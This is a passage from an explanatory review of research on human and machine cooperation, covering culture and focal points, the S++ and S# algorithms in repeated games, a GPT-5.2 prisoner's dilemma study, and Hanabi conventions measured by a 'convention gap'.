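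An average over many countries could hide such differences, but the comparison doesn't show that intuition generally favours cooperation. In both countries, most people defected quickly once their neighbours had defected. People may also choose quickly just because they find a choice easy, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that controls the timing.

Experience within a game can thus replace the habits that people bring to it. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes a similar pattern among people who played repeated games with a series of partners. They cooperated most when they started with a new partner, then adapted to what that partner did. Time pressure made no difference when they continued with a partner they already knew. The habits of a society seem to matter most at a first meeting, when people have no experience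 with each other.

### How culture helps people match

Culture matters more directly when people want to coordinate and only need to guess what the other will choose. It is well established that people can coordinate on focal points, but there are two main theories about how they do it.

Suppose two people must name the same item from a list of three sunny islands and one rainy inland city. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, which resembles the level-k models, each player starts from what people would choose without thinking, which for most is the island they like best. A player who wants to match should therefore name the most popular island. According to team reasoning, each player looks for a rule that would lead both to the same answer. The islands are hard to rank, but there is only one city, so both should name the city, even though hardly anyone would pick it as their favorite.

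In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues tested cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked some people simply to pick an item, others to guess what a picker had chosen, and others to coordinate with a partner who had the same task. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, the coordinators should favour the same items as the pickers and guessers. If the coordinators reason as a team, they may choose an item that few people pick. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Drawing partly on questionnaires, the researchers concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision.

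Experiments in *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) contradicted the simpler explanation that players choose the best reply to a partner who picks at random. The experiments used new games in which that explanation and team reasoning predict different choices. Coordination therefore takes some reasoning as well as shared associations. A cognitive hierarchy player has to know which islands are popular, and a team reasoner has to expect the partner to notice the same difference between the items, when the city that stands out could be the only one with a short name or the only one in Europe. Both kinds of reasoning use knowledge that the players share about people like themselves. Researchers have since tested language models on the same questions.

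The economists Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing tested what happens when players do not share that knowledge. For *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (2014), they recruited more than 1,000 people online, mostly in India and the United States. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gives the payoffs in *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014). Two players each chose one of three ways to divide some money, and they received it only if they chose the same one:

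| Both players choose | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| The equal division | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| The division that favours the first player | 50 cents | 20 cents |
| The division that favours the second player | 20 cents | 50 cents |

All three divisions are equilibria. The equal one is fair, but the unequal ones pay 10 cents more in total. Suppose the first player thinks that the second will choose the equal division with probability *e* and the division that favours the second player with probability *f*. Choosing the equal division is then worth an average of 30*e* cents to the first player, and accepting the one that favours the second player is worth 20*f*, so the first player does better to accept it whenever *f* is more than one and a half times *e*. As Jackson explained, someone who expects their partner to choose an unequal split may settle for 20 cents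 because the alternative is nothing.

Most players chose the equal division, but players in India chose an unequal one more often than players in the United States, sometimes even when it left them with the smaller share. Players predicted the choices of people from their own country better than those of people from the other. They wrongly expected people from the other country to choose unequal divisions as often as people from their own did. Pairs from the same country chose the same division more often than mixed pairs and earned more.

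This comes close to a direct test of the claim about shared culture. All the players knew the rules and payoffs, but mixed pairs still did worse. Players in these pairs lacked accurate information about each other and didn't realise it. Analysing the payoffs more carefully would not have corrected their expectations. They might have done better if they had known how people in the other country usually play, but they still would not have known who should adjust to whom.

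Whether someone lives in India or the United States is only a rough measure of their culture. Thirty cents buys more in India, and people who take part in online studies may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes an experiment that compared people with more in common, 122 high- and low-caste men in 10 villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The men all spoke the same language and learned the stag hunt from the same team, then played it repeatedly in fixed pairs.

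In earlier experiments with American students, nearly all such pairs learned to cooperate. The findings from Uttar Pradesh, together with ethnographic evidence, suggest that cultures differ in whether people take a loss caused by someone else's action as an insult. A man who tries to cooperate when his partner does not can treat the loss as a misunderstanding and try again, or he can feel insulted and retaliate. The researchers connect the second reaction with a culture of honour. Two men could therefore coordinate badly because they share such a culture, and the norms that Crandall and his co-authors say help cooperation would then hinder it.

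In *Collectivism-individualism*, people from a more collectivist background coordinated better without communicating than people from a more individualist one, but the researchers' choice of games may explain part of the difference.

### Conventions that people invent on the spot

Strangers sometimes cooperate without a convention for the task. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) gives an example from James Cook's meeting with the people of Tierra del Fuego. Two islanders stepped forward, displayed large sticks and threw them aside. Cook understood that they came in peace, and the two sides were soon exchanging gifts.

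To study this ability, Misyak and colleagues had 22 students at the University of Warwick play a computer game in pairs. The sender could see which of three boxes held bananas and which held scorpions. The receiver could not see this but was the only one who could open the boxes, using one axe for each. Both wanted the receiver to open as many boxes of bananas as possible and avoid the scorpions. The sender could communicate only by placing one or two tokens on the boxes. The game lasted 64 rounds, and the computer matched players with a new partner each round, so no pair could build up a private code.

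When there was one banana and one token, senders almost always put the token on the banana. The important test had two bananas, one scorpion and still only one token. A token on a banana would leave the receiver to guess which of the other two boxes held the second banana, whereas a token on the scorpion would show where both bananas were if the receiver understood it as a warning. The players had never agreed that a token could mean "avoid this box", and in the simpler rounds it meant the opposite.

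The experimenters then changed one feature at a time. In some rounds, they added a second token or took away one of the receiver's two axes. In others, they used a wall to hide a display that showed the receiver how many bananas there were. The last column shows how often senders marked the scorpion when there were two bananas and one scorpion.

| Tokens | Axes | Receiver can see how many bananas there are | Senders who marked the scorpion |
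|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 91% |
| 1 | 2 | No | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 32% |

Receivers changed their interpretation in much the same way. Marking the scorpion was the most common choice even in the first round that called for it, so players did not need trial and error to discover it. *How could we make a social robot?* attributes the result to virtual bargaining, in which players act on an imagined agreement.

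The differences between the rows suggest the limits of this ability. With one token and two axes, one rule was clearly better when both players knew there were two bananas, and they nearly always found it. When the wall hid that fact from the receiver, senders split about evenly. With a single axe, either rule would have worked perfectly because the receiver needed only one banana. About two-thirds of senders marked a banana and a third marked the scorpion. As with the ten equal levers, good reasoning did not help them choose between two equally good rules.

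The experiment shows that people don't need to have learned every convention they use. They can invent one in seconds and reverse it in the next round, as long as both see the same situation and each can rely on the other to look for the sensible interpretation. But the players were students at one university who had read the same instructions and probably shared many habits of communication, such as marking a thing to draw attention to it, so the experiment can't show whether people with little culture in common would do as well. Cook's meeting suggests that they sometimes can, though this is one story, and accounts of meetings in which the two sides understood each other are more likely to survive.

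The evidence for the role of shared culture is stronger than the evidence for intuition. Jackson and Xing found that people match more often with partners from their own population, whereas the effect of intuition nearly vanished once researchers pooled enough experiments and excluded appeals to emotion. The evidence on culture is strongest for coordination games, in which people use shared expectations to predict what a partner will do. In social dilemmas, culture may make people more or less willing to cooperate, depending on what they have learned from it.

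## What let a learning algorithm cooperate with people in repeated games?

Repeating a game can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but it doesn't ensure the players reach it. Crandall and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could establish lasting cooperation with people. It had to do well in many games and with many kinds of partner. It also had to learn within a few rounds, because people won't play the thousands of rounds that many learning algorithms need.

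### A contest between 25 algorithms

They first compared 25 existing algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science. The algorithms played one another in repeated games with two players and two actions each. There are 144 such games in which each player ranks the four possible outcomes without ties, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each game lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

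Crandall and his co-authors ranked the algorithms on six measures. Three were an algorithm's average payoff, how often it was the best choice against a particular partner, and its worst result. The other three tested how it performed in a changing population, using two elimination tournaments and a simulation of 10,000 generations in which successful algorithms became more common. The table gives some results, averaged over the six measures and three game lengths.

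| Algorithm | Approach | Average rank | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | Selects from a set of strategies | 1.2 | 1, 2 |
| Bully | Demands the larger share | 4.8 | 1, 20 |
| M-Qubed | Learns slowly from rewards | 13.2 | 3, 21 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Copies the partner's last move, with some forgiveness | 15.3 | 8, 23 |
| Exp3 | Minimises regret | 17.2 | 6, 25 |
| GIGA-WoLF | Minimises regret | 18.1 | 13, 23 |
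| Random | Chooses at random | 24.4 | 23, 25 |

Only S++, which Crandall had published in 2014, ranked near the top on every measure at every game length. Tit-for-tat does well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it was not consistently effective in the other games. M-Qubed ranked between 14th and 21st at the two shorter lengths. It learned enough to rank between 3rd and 5th in games of 50,000 rounds, but a person would play far fewer rounds than that.

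The methods that minimise regret did poorly, although they are central to the best poker programs. Regret is the difference between what an algorithm earned and what its best strategy would have earned against the moves its partner actually made. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, uses tit-for-tat to show why minimising regret can mislead. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, an algorithm that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, for a total of 24. It has no regret, because defecting was the best reply to each move tit-for-tat made, but an algorithm that always cooperates would have earned 60.

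Yet the defector has no regret, because its partner defected 19 times and cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3 in total. The cooperator has a regret of 40, because defecting against its partner's 20 cooperative moves would have earned 100. The calculation ignores how the partner would have reacted. This omission does little harm in a zero-sum game such as poker.

Crandall and his co-authors then paired S++ with people in four games of at least 50 rounds. They counted a round as cooperative if the players chose the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 and gets 3 from mutual cooperation, so the product is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. Taking turns to exploit each other gives each player an average of 2.5, for a product of only 2.25. S++ cooperated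 well with copies of itself. With a person, it reached the cooperative solution in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people did no better.

### How S++ selects a strategy

Before the first round, S++ uses the payoffs to work out what deals the players could make. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could both always cooperate, or one could always exploit the other. They could also alternate between two of these outcomes. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates every second round, the first earns an average of 1.5 per round and the second earns 4. S++ leaves out longer cycles because partners would struggle to recognise them.

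In the version that played with people, S++ kept five deals and built two strategies from each: one that does its own part of the deal, and a trigger strategy that also punishes a partner who gains by breaking it. It had three other strategies, including one that protects against heavy losses and one that learns the best response to the partner's behaviour, for a total of 13. Crandall calls these strategies "experts".

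S++ also keeps an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. Each expert *e*ⱼ has a potential, ρⱼ, the highest average payoff it can be expected to earn. S++ first discards the experts whose potential is too low. Crandall and colleagues write this as

*E*(*t*) = { *e*ⱼ ∈ *E* : ρⱼ(*t*) ≥ α(*t*) },

where *E* is the full set of experts and *E*(*t*) is the set still under consideration in round *t*. S++ then selects one of them by a satisficing rule, meaning that it settles for a result that is good enough. It tends to stay with an expert that meets the aspiration level and to try another when the current one falls short. After following the selected expert for *m* rounds, it updates its aspiration:

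α(*t* + *m*) ← λᵐ α(*t*) + (1 − λᵐ) *R*.

Here *R* is the average payoff over those *m* rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes. The aspiration starts high, so S++ tries ambitious strategies first and considers more modest ones after these fail. When two copies of S++ played Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, both first demanded the outcome that was better for themselves, then settled on a fair one.

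Discarding experts also makes S++ easier for its partners to understand. Crandall found that other algorithms of this kind cycled through many experts to find out which worked, and that their behaviour looked incoherent to partners. An algorithm that tries fewer strategies behaves more consistently, so its partner can adapt to it more easily.

### Adding messages

S++ still cooperated poorly with people, and Crandall and his co-authors suspected this was because it could not communicate. They added cheap talk and called the new algorithm S#. At the start of each round, both players could send messages from a list of 19 before seeing what the other had sent.

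In S#, each expert has a diagram that links events in the game to messages. A trigger strategy begins by proposing a deal and threatening to punish a partner who breaks it. If the partner complies, S# sends praise. If the partner gains by breaking the deal, S# sends a complaint and a warning, then gloating messages while it carries out the punishment, and finally a message of forgiveness. Neuroscience News quotes some of the messages, including "Sweet. We are getting rich!" and "Curse you!"

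The partner's proposals also affect which expert S# selects. If *E*cong(*t*) is the set of experts that fit the partner's latest proposal, S# selects from

*E*(*t*) = { *e*ⱼ ∈ *E*cong(*t*) : ρⱼ(*t*) ≥ α(*t*) }.

If no expert passes both tests, S# ignores the proposal and selects as S++ would. A partner could exploit S#'s use of proposals by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# uses a partner's proposals less often the more the partner breaks them. S# also tends to stop sending messages when the partner keeps ignoring S#'s proposals. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) describes a related algorithm in which the chance of sending a message starts at 100% and falls by 10 percentage points with each ignored proposal, to 10% after nine.

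An invented episode in the same prisoner's dilemma shows how these parts work together. Suppose that S# starts with an aspiration of 4, which it could earn if its partner always cooperated and it cooperated every second round. The partner proposes that both always cooperate. This would earn S# only 3 a round, so S# does not accept. The partner rejects the unequal deal, and both defect for four rounds, earning 1 each time. If λ is 0.9, the new aspiration is

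0.9⁴ × 4 + (1 − 0.9⁴) × 1 ≈ 2.97.

Experts that offer mutual cooperation now qualify alongside those that demand more, but S# rules out the more demanding ones because of the partner's proposal. It then selects a trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation, and the two players cooperate for several rounds.

Then the partner defects and gets 5, leaving S# with 0. S# announces a punishment and defects until the partner has earned less than it would have earned by cooperating. If the partner keeps defecting, it has 5 + 1 = 6 points after one round of punishment, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. After a second round of punishment, it has 7 instead of 9, so S# announces forgiveness and offers the deal again.

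While cooperation lasts, S# earns 3 a round, and its aspiration approaches 3 without rising above it. Its current strategy therefore always meets that aspiration, so S# does not switch to another. An algorithm that experiments at random would eventually defect on a cooperative partner. The speed of the episode depends on λ. At 0.99, the value Crandall used in 2014, the aspiration would take about 40 rounds to fall below 3.

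### How people played with S#

Crandall and his co-authors ran three studies, in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the third, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a game in which players do best by taking turns. The interface did not show them whether their partner was a person or the learning algorithm S#.

Without messages, neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often. For both kinds of pair, messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated. Many participants could not tell S# from a person, although S# sent more threats and insults and people sent more praise. Participants also rated the two kinds of partner similarly for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages. The study had so few participants that it could have missed modest differences.

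Two copies of S# cooperated more than pairs of people or mixed pairs did. Even without messages, they cooperated about as often as pairs of people who could exchange them. Crandall and his co-authors attribute this to two differences. After a few rounds of mutual cooperation, S# rarely defected first, but many people did, which almost always reduced their own payoff. Many people also broke promises, while S# usually did what it had proposed, because its proposals came from the strategy it was about to follow.

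Crandall and colleagues estimated that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, and had otherwise behaved the same, pairs of people would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S#. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg also found broken promises when they let people announce their intended moves in a repeated game. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally.

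S# is loyal because its satisficing rule keeps a strategy that earns enough, and it is honest because its designers tied its messages to its plans. Loyalty and honesty therefore took little computation, but they did not come from intuition. People presumably had more intuition about each other than S# did, yet they broke more agreements.

The satisficing rule has something in common with intuition. Crandall and his co-authors compare it to recognition-primed decision-making, the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experienced people act on the first workable option that comes to mind. When they gave the same strategies to more conventional selection methods, those methods built good relationships in far fewer situations, so how an algorithm selects among its strategies made a large difference. The quick choice during play still depends on strategies that S# calculated beforehand.

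### Which messages mattered

Messages could help by conveying plans, expressing emotion or making a partner seem friendly. To separate these effects, Oudah and colleagues gave S# four styles of communication. They had 96 people in Abu Dhabi play four games of 50 rounds, one against each style. One style followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, avoiding criticism and giving praise. Another insulted the partner, a third stated facts without emotion, and the fourth sent no messages but still responded to the partner's proposals.

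The silent style got the least cooperation from people and earned the lowest payoffs, below even the insulting style. The researchers found essentially no difference between the friendly and factual styles on any measure, including how much people liked their partner, so S# did not need to express emotion to cooperate well.

In a second study, with 48 people in Utah, they tested the friendly style with and without the ability to propose plans and understand the partner's proposals. The friendly style did best on every measure when it could exchange plans, but did no detectably better than silence when it couldn't. Cheap talk seems to have helped mainly by letting the partners tell each other what to do next, although people still liked a friendly partner better than an insulting one.

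The first study also compared S# with a more lenient algorithm. After a partner exploited it, S# retaliated immediately 76% of the time, compared with 27% for the lenient algorithm. People earned more with the lenient partner because they could often exploit it without punishment. When both algorithms sent messages, S# earned more than the lenient one, and people rated it just as highly when the messages were friendly or factual. S#'s messages thus helped people predict its behavior, and its readiness to retaliate gave them a reason to cooperate.

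Exchanging plans also requires a common language. In the simple games, a message could name the exact moves. Crandall and his co-authors also used a game in which two players divide nine blocks. If both settle for equal sets, each gets 18 points. If one takes the best set, that player gets 40 and the other gets 10, so players who alternate who gets the best set average 25. In this game the algorithm could only send general messages such as "Let's cooperate", and people had to infer that this meant taking turns. Such messages substantially raised the payoffs of an early version of S#, even though it could not yet respond to what people sent. It relied on its partners to understand words like "cooperate" and "fair". The studies did not test a machine that lacked even this small amount of shared culture.

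### A language model as the partner

A large language model can converse without a list of prepared phrases. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested whether this ability helps people cooperate with such a model. They had 234 people at two British universities play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Those who played GPT-5.2 knew their partner was an AI, unlike the participants who played S#.

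When both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and when both defected, each got 17. A player who defected on a cooperator got 37, and the cooperator got 0. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another. Each person played seven games, with a new partner or a reset AI each time. Some people could not chat with the AI, some chatted with it once before the game, and some chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

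| Partner | Chat | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before the game | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% | 69% |

One conversation produced almost the whole effect. The payoffs help to explain why. Suppose a player thinks that the partner will cooperate until someone defects, with probability *p*, and will otherwise always defect. A game lasts five rounds on average. A player who starts by cooperating, and stops if the partner defects, can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points from the cooperative partner and 4 × 17 = 68 from the other. A player who always defects can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 and 5 × 17 = 85. Starting with cooperation is better when

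150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) > 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*),

which is true if *p* is more than about 0.27. A self-interested player therefore needs only modest confidence in the partner, and a single credible conversation can provide it.

This confidence in GPT-5.2 was justified even without chat, because it cooperated in the first round of nearly every game in all three groups. People cooperated in the first round only 50–65% of the time when they could not chat with it, compared with 85–93% when they chatted every round. Experience seems to have had some of the same effect, but more slowly. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. When cooperation broke down in this group, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time.

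Chatting before every round may have added so little because the AI seldom defected first, leaving few disagreements to resolve. In conversations with the AI, players followed through on 94–98% of their conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish.

Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of a machine penalty, where people cooperate less with an AI than with a person, among people who could chat. Mutual cooperation was 14 points higher with the AI, but this exaggerates the difference in how people treated the two partners, since the AI rarely defected. People cooperated only about 8 points more with the AI, and in the last three games chance could explain the difference. The experiment had no pairs of people who couldn't chat, so it can't show whether chat increases cooperation more with an AI than with a person.

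The researchers also estimated which strategies people used. Without chat, about 40% of people seemed to defect always, and another 40% to cooperate until the first defection and never again. Always defecting almost disappeared once people could chat. Among people who chatted every round, the most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat (40%), while the most common with the AI was to cooperate whatever it did (also 40%). These two strategies differ only after somebody has defected, and fewer than one in six rounds came after a defection when people chatted with the AI. The estimates therefore don't reliably separate the two strategies, and are weak evidence that people placed unusual trust in the AI.

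The same model, with the same reasoning setting, played in all three AI groups, so extra computation in choosing moves can't explain why one conversation raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%. The conversations depended on a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, whereas S# cooperated with people using only 19 messages. Neither experiment varied the partner's computing power while keeping its messages the same, so neither shows whether a language model that reasoned less would have cooperated with people just as well.

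## What do people's conventions add in the card game Hanabi?

S# and GPT-5.2 could tell people in words what they planned to do. In the card game Hanabi, players can say very little, so they depend on a shared understanding of what a hint means. They also share a single score, so nobody gains by refusing to cooperate. The difficulty is working out what a partner means and will do next.

### Why a hint can mean more than it says

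In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed the game as a test for AI. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5 in each colour. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, which the team can recover by discarding cards or completing stacks. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards played successfully, up to 25, but a team that loses all three lives gets 0.

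A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore have to convey more than the literal meaning of their hints. Suppose the red stack is empty and Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red. Bob doesn't know that the card is a 1, but he can ask himself why she mentioned it and conclude that he should play it.

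Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which can't be played yet, but Carol will probably assume that it can. Bob, whose turn comes before Carol's, sees that this would be a mistake. He reasons that Alice would give such a hint only if he held the red 1 in a predictable place, such as his newest card. He plays that card and Carol then plays hers, so one hint leads to two cards being played.

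Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners in their first game use hints to mark playable cards, and play cards they have only partly identified. Like the students who marked bananas and scorpions, beginners can work out some of the meaning on the spot. A finesse also requires both players to have the same idea of which card counts as predictable.

### High scores that depend on the partner

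Bard and colleagues trained agents by self-play for 20 billion turns, which took up to an estimated 100 years of processor time. In two-player games, the best agent averaged 22.7 points when playing with a copy of itself. When agents from separate training runs played together, scores fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. One agent had learned to use colour hints to mean that its partner could discard the fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

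Programs with hand-written rules could be just as fragile. SmartBot tracked what each player knew, assuming that everyone followed its rules, and averaged 23.0 points with a copy of itself. When the researchers paired it with their learned agents, it crashed because they made moves that it assumed nobody would make.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects two-player scores from several papers. Test conditions varied, so small differences in score mean little.

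| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard and colleagues' self-play agent | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD, a later self-play agent | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The third agent coordinated well with agents trained the same way but badly with people. Agents can evidently agree on conventions that people don't share. The scores with people come from a small test by Hu and colleagues, in which each person played only one game with each agent.

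In a larger comparison, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot without knowing which was which. They expected people to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it, because its training prepared it for unfamiliar partners. But scores did not differ significantly, and people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. The study was small, and its participants tended to rate themselves as experienced players, so the preference may not hold for people in general.

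### Measuring what players read into hints

A low score can show that two partners misunderstood each other, but it doesn't show which hints they misread. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, therefore compared how often plays failed with how often they should have failed if hints meant only what they said. For *N* plays, the convention gap is

(1/*N*) Σ *p̂*ᵢ − (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ,

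where *p̂*ᵢ is the predicted probability that play *i* fails, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it does fail and 0 if it succeeds. The prediction uses the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see, but ignores why the partner chose those hints.

In the paper's example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card will fit only if it is the red 2 or a blue 4. The player can also see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. This leaves the following numbers of unseen copies, with the playable ones in bold:

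| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 0 | **2** | 1 |

Three of the eight unseen cards would fit, so the predicted probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made many plays like this one and only 10% failed, their convention gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold. The shuffle must be fair, the player must use only information from the game itself, and the partner's choices must reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank would meet the third condition. Such a partner would be equally likely to make the same choices under every deal that fits what the player has seen, so counting the unseen cards gives the true probability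 of failure. In about two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices carried extra information. That information need not come from an arbitrary convention, since a partner who prefers to point out playable cards can also create a gap. In one simulation with such a partner, a program that played whatever card the partner had hinted had a gap of 15.5 points.

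The researchers applied the measure to recorded games between people, recorded games between people and AI partners, and simulated games between rule-based agents. For the mixed pairs, the table includes only the people's plays.

| Players | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
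| Pairs of rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The rule-based agents' gap is close to zero largely because they took few risks. In 82% of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so the gap was zero regardless of what the partner's hints conveyed. When the card was not certain to fit, the agents did 3.5 points worse than predicted, while people in human pairs did 45 points better than predicted.

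People playing with other people would have done worse by relying on an exact count of the cards. On the turns when they played a card, the safest card by that count would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the cards they chose. The count was accurate but left out what the partner's choice of hint suggested.

### Partners that hint with a purpose

The games between people and AI came from an earlier experiment that randomly assigned one of three AI partners to each game. Outer gave hints containing information the person lacked. Intentional chose each hint to get the person to take a particular action. Full did the same, and also interpreted the person's hints as requests to play or discard.

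| AI partner | Predicted failures of people's plays | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took similar risks with all three partners, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer. The difference remained when Fukushima and colleagues compared games played by the same people with different partners.

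Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other partners' hints did, but fewer for the cards they pointed to. Only 44% of the cards that Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people played a card in response to a hint, the play failed 31% of the time if the hint came from Outer and about 8% of the time if it came from either of the others. People seem to have treated hints as suggestions to play, which worked better with Full and Intentional than with Outer.

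Full and Intentional followed short lists of rules, which included a simple prediction of how a person would respond to each hint. Neither had learned from records of people. As with S#'s 19 messages, a little built-in knowledge about people seems to have made a large difference.

People's habits of interpretation can also mislead them. People sometimes played a card that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, 22.3% of these plays failed, compared with a literal prediction of 68.5%. With AI partners, 84.3% failed, compared with a prediction of 72.2%. People may have read messages into the AI's behaviour that weren't there, although a higher failure rate than predicted does not prove this.

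The comparison between the three AI partners is more reliable than the comparison between human and mixed pairs. The human pairs played on hanab.live, a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, and may have picked up extra information from chat or how long a partner took to move. The mixed pairs took part in an academic study in which two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. Giving every participant equal weight reduces the gap between human and mixed pairs from 16.4 to 14.6 points. The data are observational, so they can't show how much of the remaining gap came from having an AI partner.

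A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better play. Full had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays, but 15.4% of them failed. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card unless it was certain to fit, so they almost never failed and had gaps of zero. A player that takes no risks has a gap of zero however informative its partner's hints are, so the gap can't measure how much information passes between partners.

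### Conventions that agents find without people

Off-belief learning starts from a partner that acts at random and builds up the meaning of actions level by level, without using data from human games. Fukushima and Puphal compared agents at five levels, each paired with a copy of itself, to the same human pairs from hanab.live.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
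|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |

About three-quarters of the gap at level 5 came from playing a card immediately after the partner named its colour. The literal prediction was that 41% of these plays would fail, but only 0.8% did. People use the same convention, and their gap between predicted and actual failures is almost identical, at about 41 points. Computation alone can therefore lead to a convention that people also follow. This convention is probably easier to find than which side of the road to drive on, because pointing out a playable card is useful in itself.

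Level 5 averaged 24.16 points a game, compared with 18.52 for the human pairs, so people's larger gap doesn't mean that they played better.

People and agents differed most when a hint pointed to one card and the player immediately played another. When the hint was a colour, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5. In some cases, people played a card that no hint had ever touched. The literal prediction was that 69.6% of these plays would fail, but only 5.7% did. This pattern matches the finesse as the hanab.live community teaches it, where a player gives a hint to get their partner to play a different card, in an agreed position.

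Such plays made up only about 4% of people's plays. Judging by their frequency and gaps, they contributed about 2 points to the total human gap of 26. They contributed almost nothing to level 5's gap, which was 4.5 points smaller overall. People also had a larger gap than level 5 early and late in the game.

Reasoning beyond level 2 did not clearly bring the agents closer to people. Fukushima and Puphal excluded situations in which the gap was larger for people than for agents at any level. In the remaining situations, level 1 differed from people by an average of 15.9 points and level 2 by 4.1, but level 5 was not significantly closer than level 2. The researchers suggest that agents may be unable to represent a hint about a different card if they interpret each action as the choice of a fixed earlier policy.

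More sophisticated reasoning can lower scores if the partner doesn't share it. Two level-1 agents averaged 21.09 points, but a level-1 agent paired with a level-5 agent averaged only 19.33. The level-5 agent treated colour hints as invitations to play. These plays failed 13.3% of the time when the hint came from a level-1 agent, compared with 0.8% when it came from another level-5 agent. Agents at levels 2 to 5 worked well together, apparently because they used similar conventions.

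Fukushima and Puphal tested how much the conventions mattered by preventing level-5 agents from using some of them. When the agents could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, they often played it a turn later, and their score fell by 2 points. When they could not ever play cards known only by colour, the score fell by almost 6. Blocking eight smaller categories of play together reduced the score by 1.84 points, although the losses from blocking them one at a time added up to only 0.77. The agents could apparently replace one convention with another, so a convention's share of the gap does not reliably show how important it is. Level-5 agents made too few finesse-like plays for the researchers to test them in the same way.

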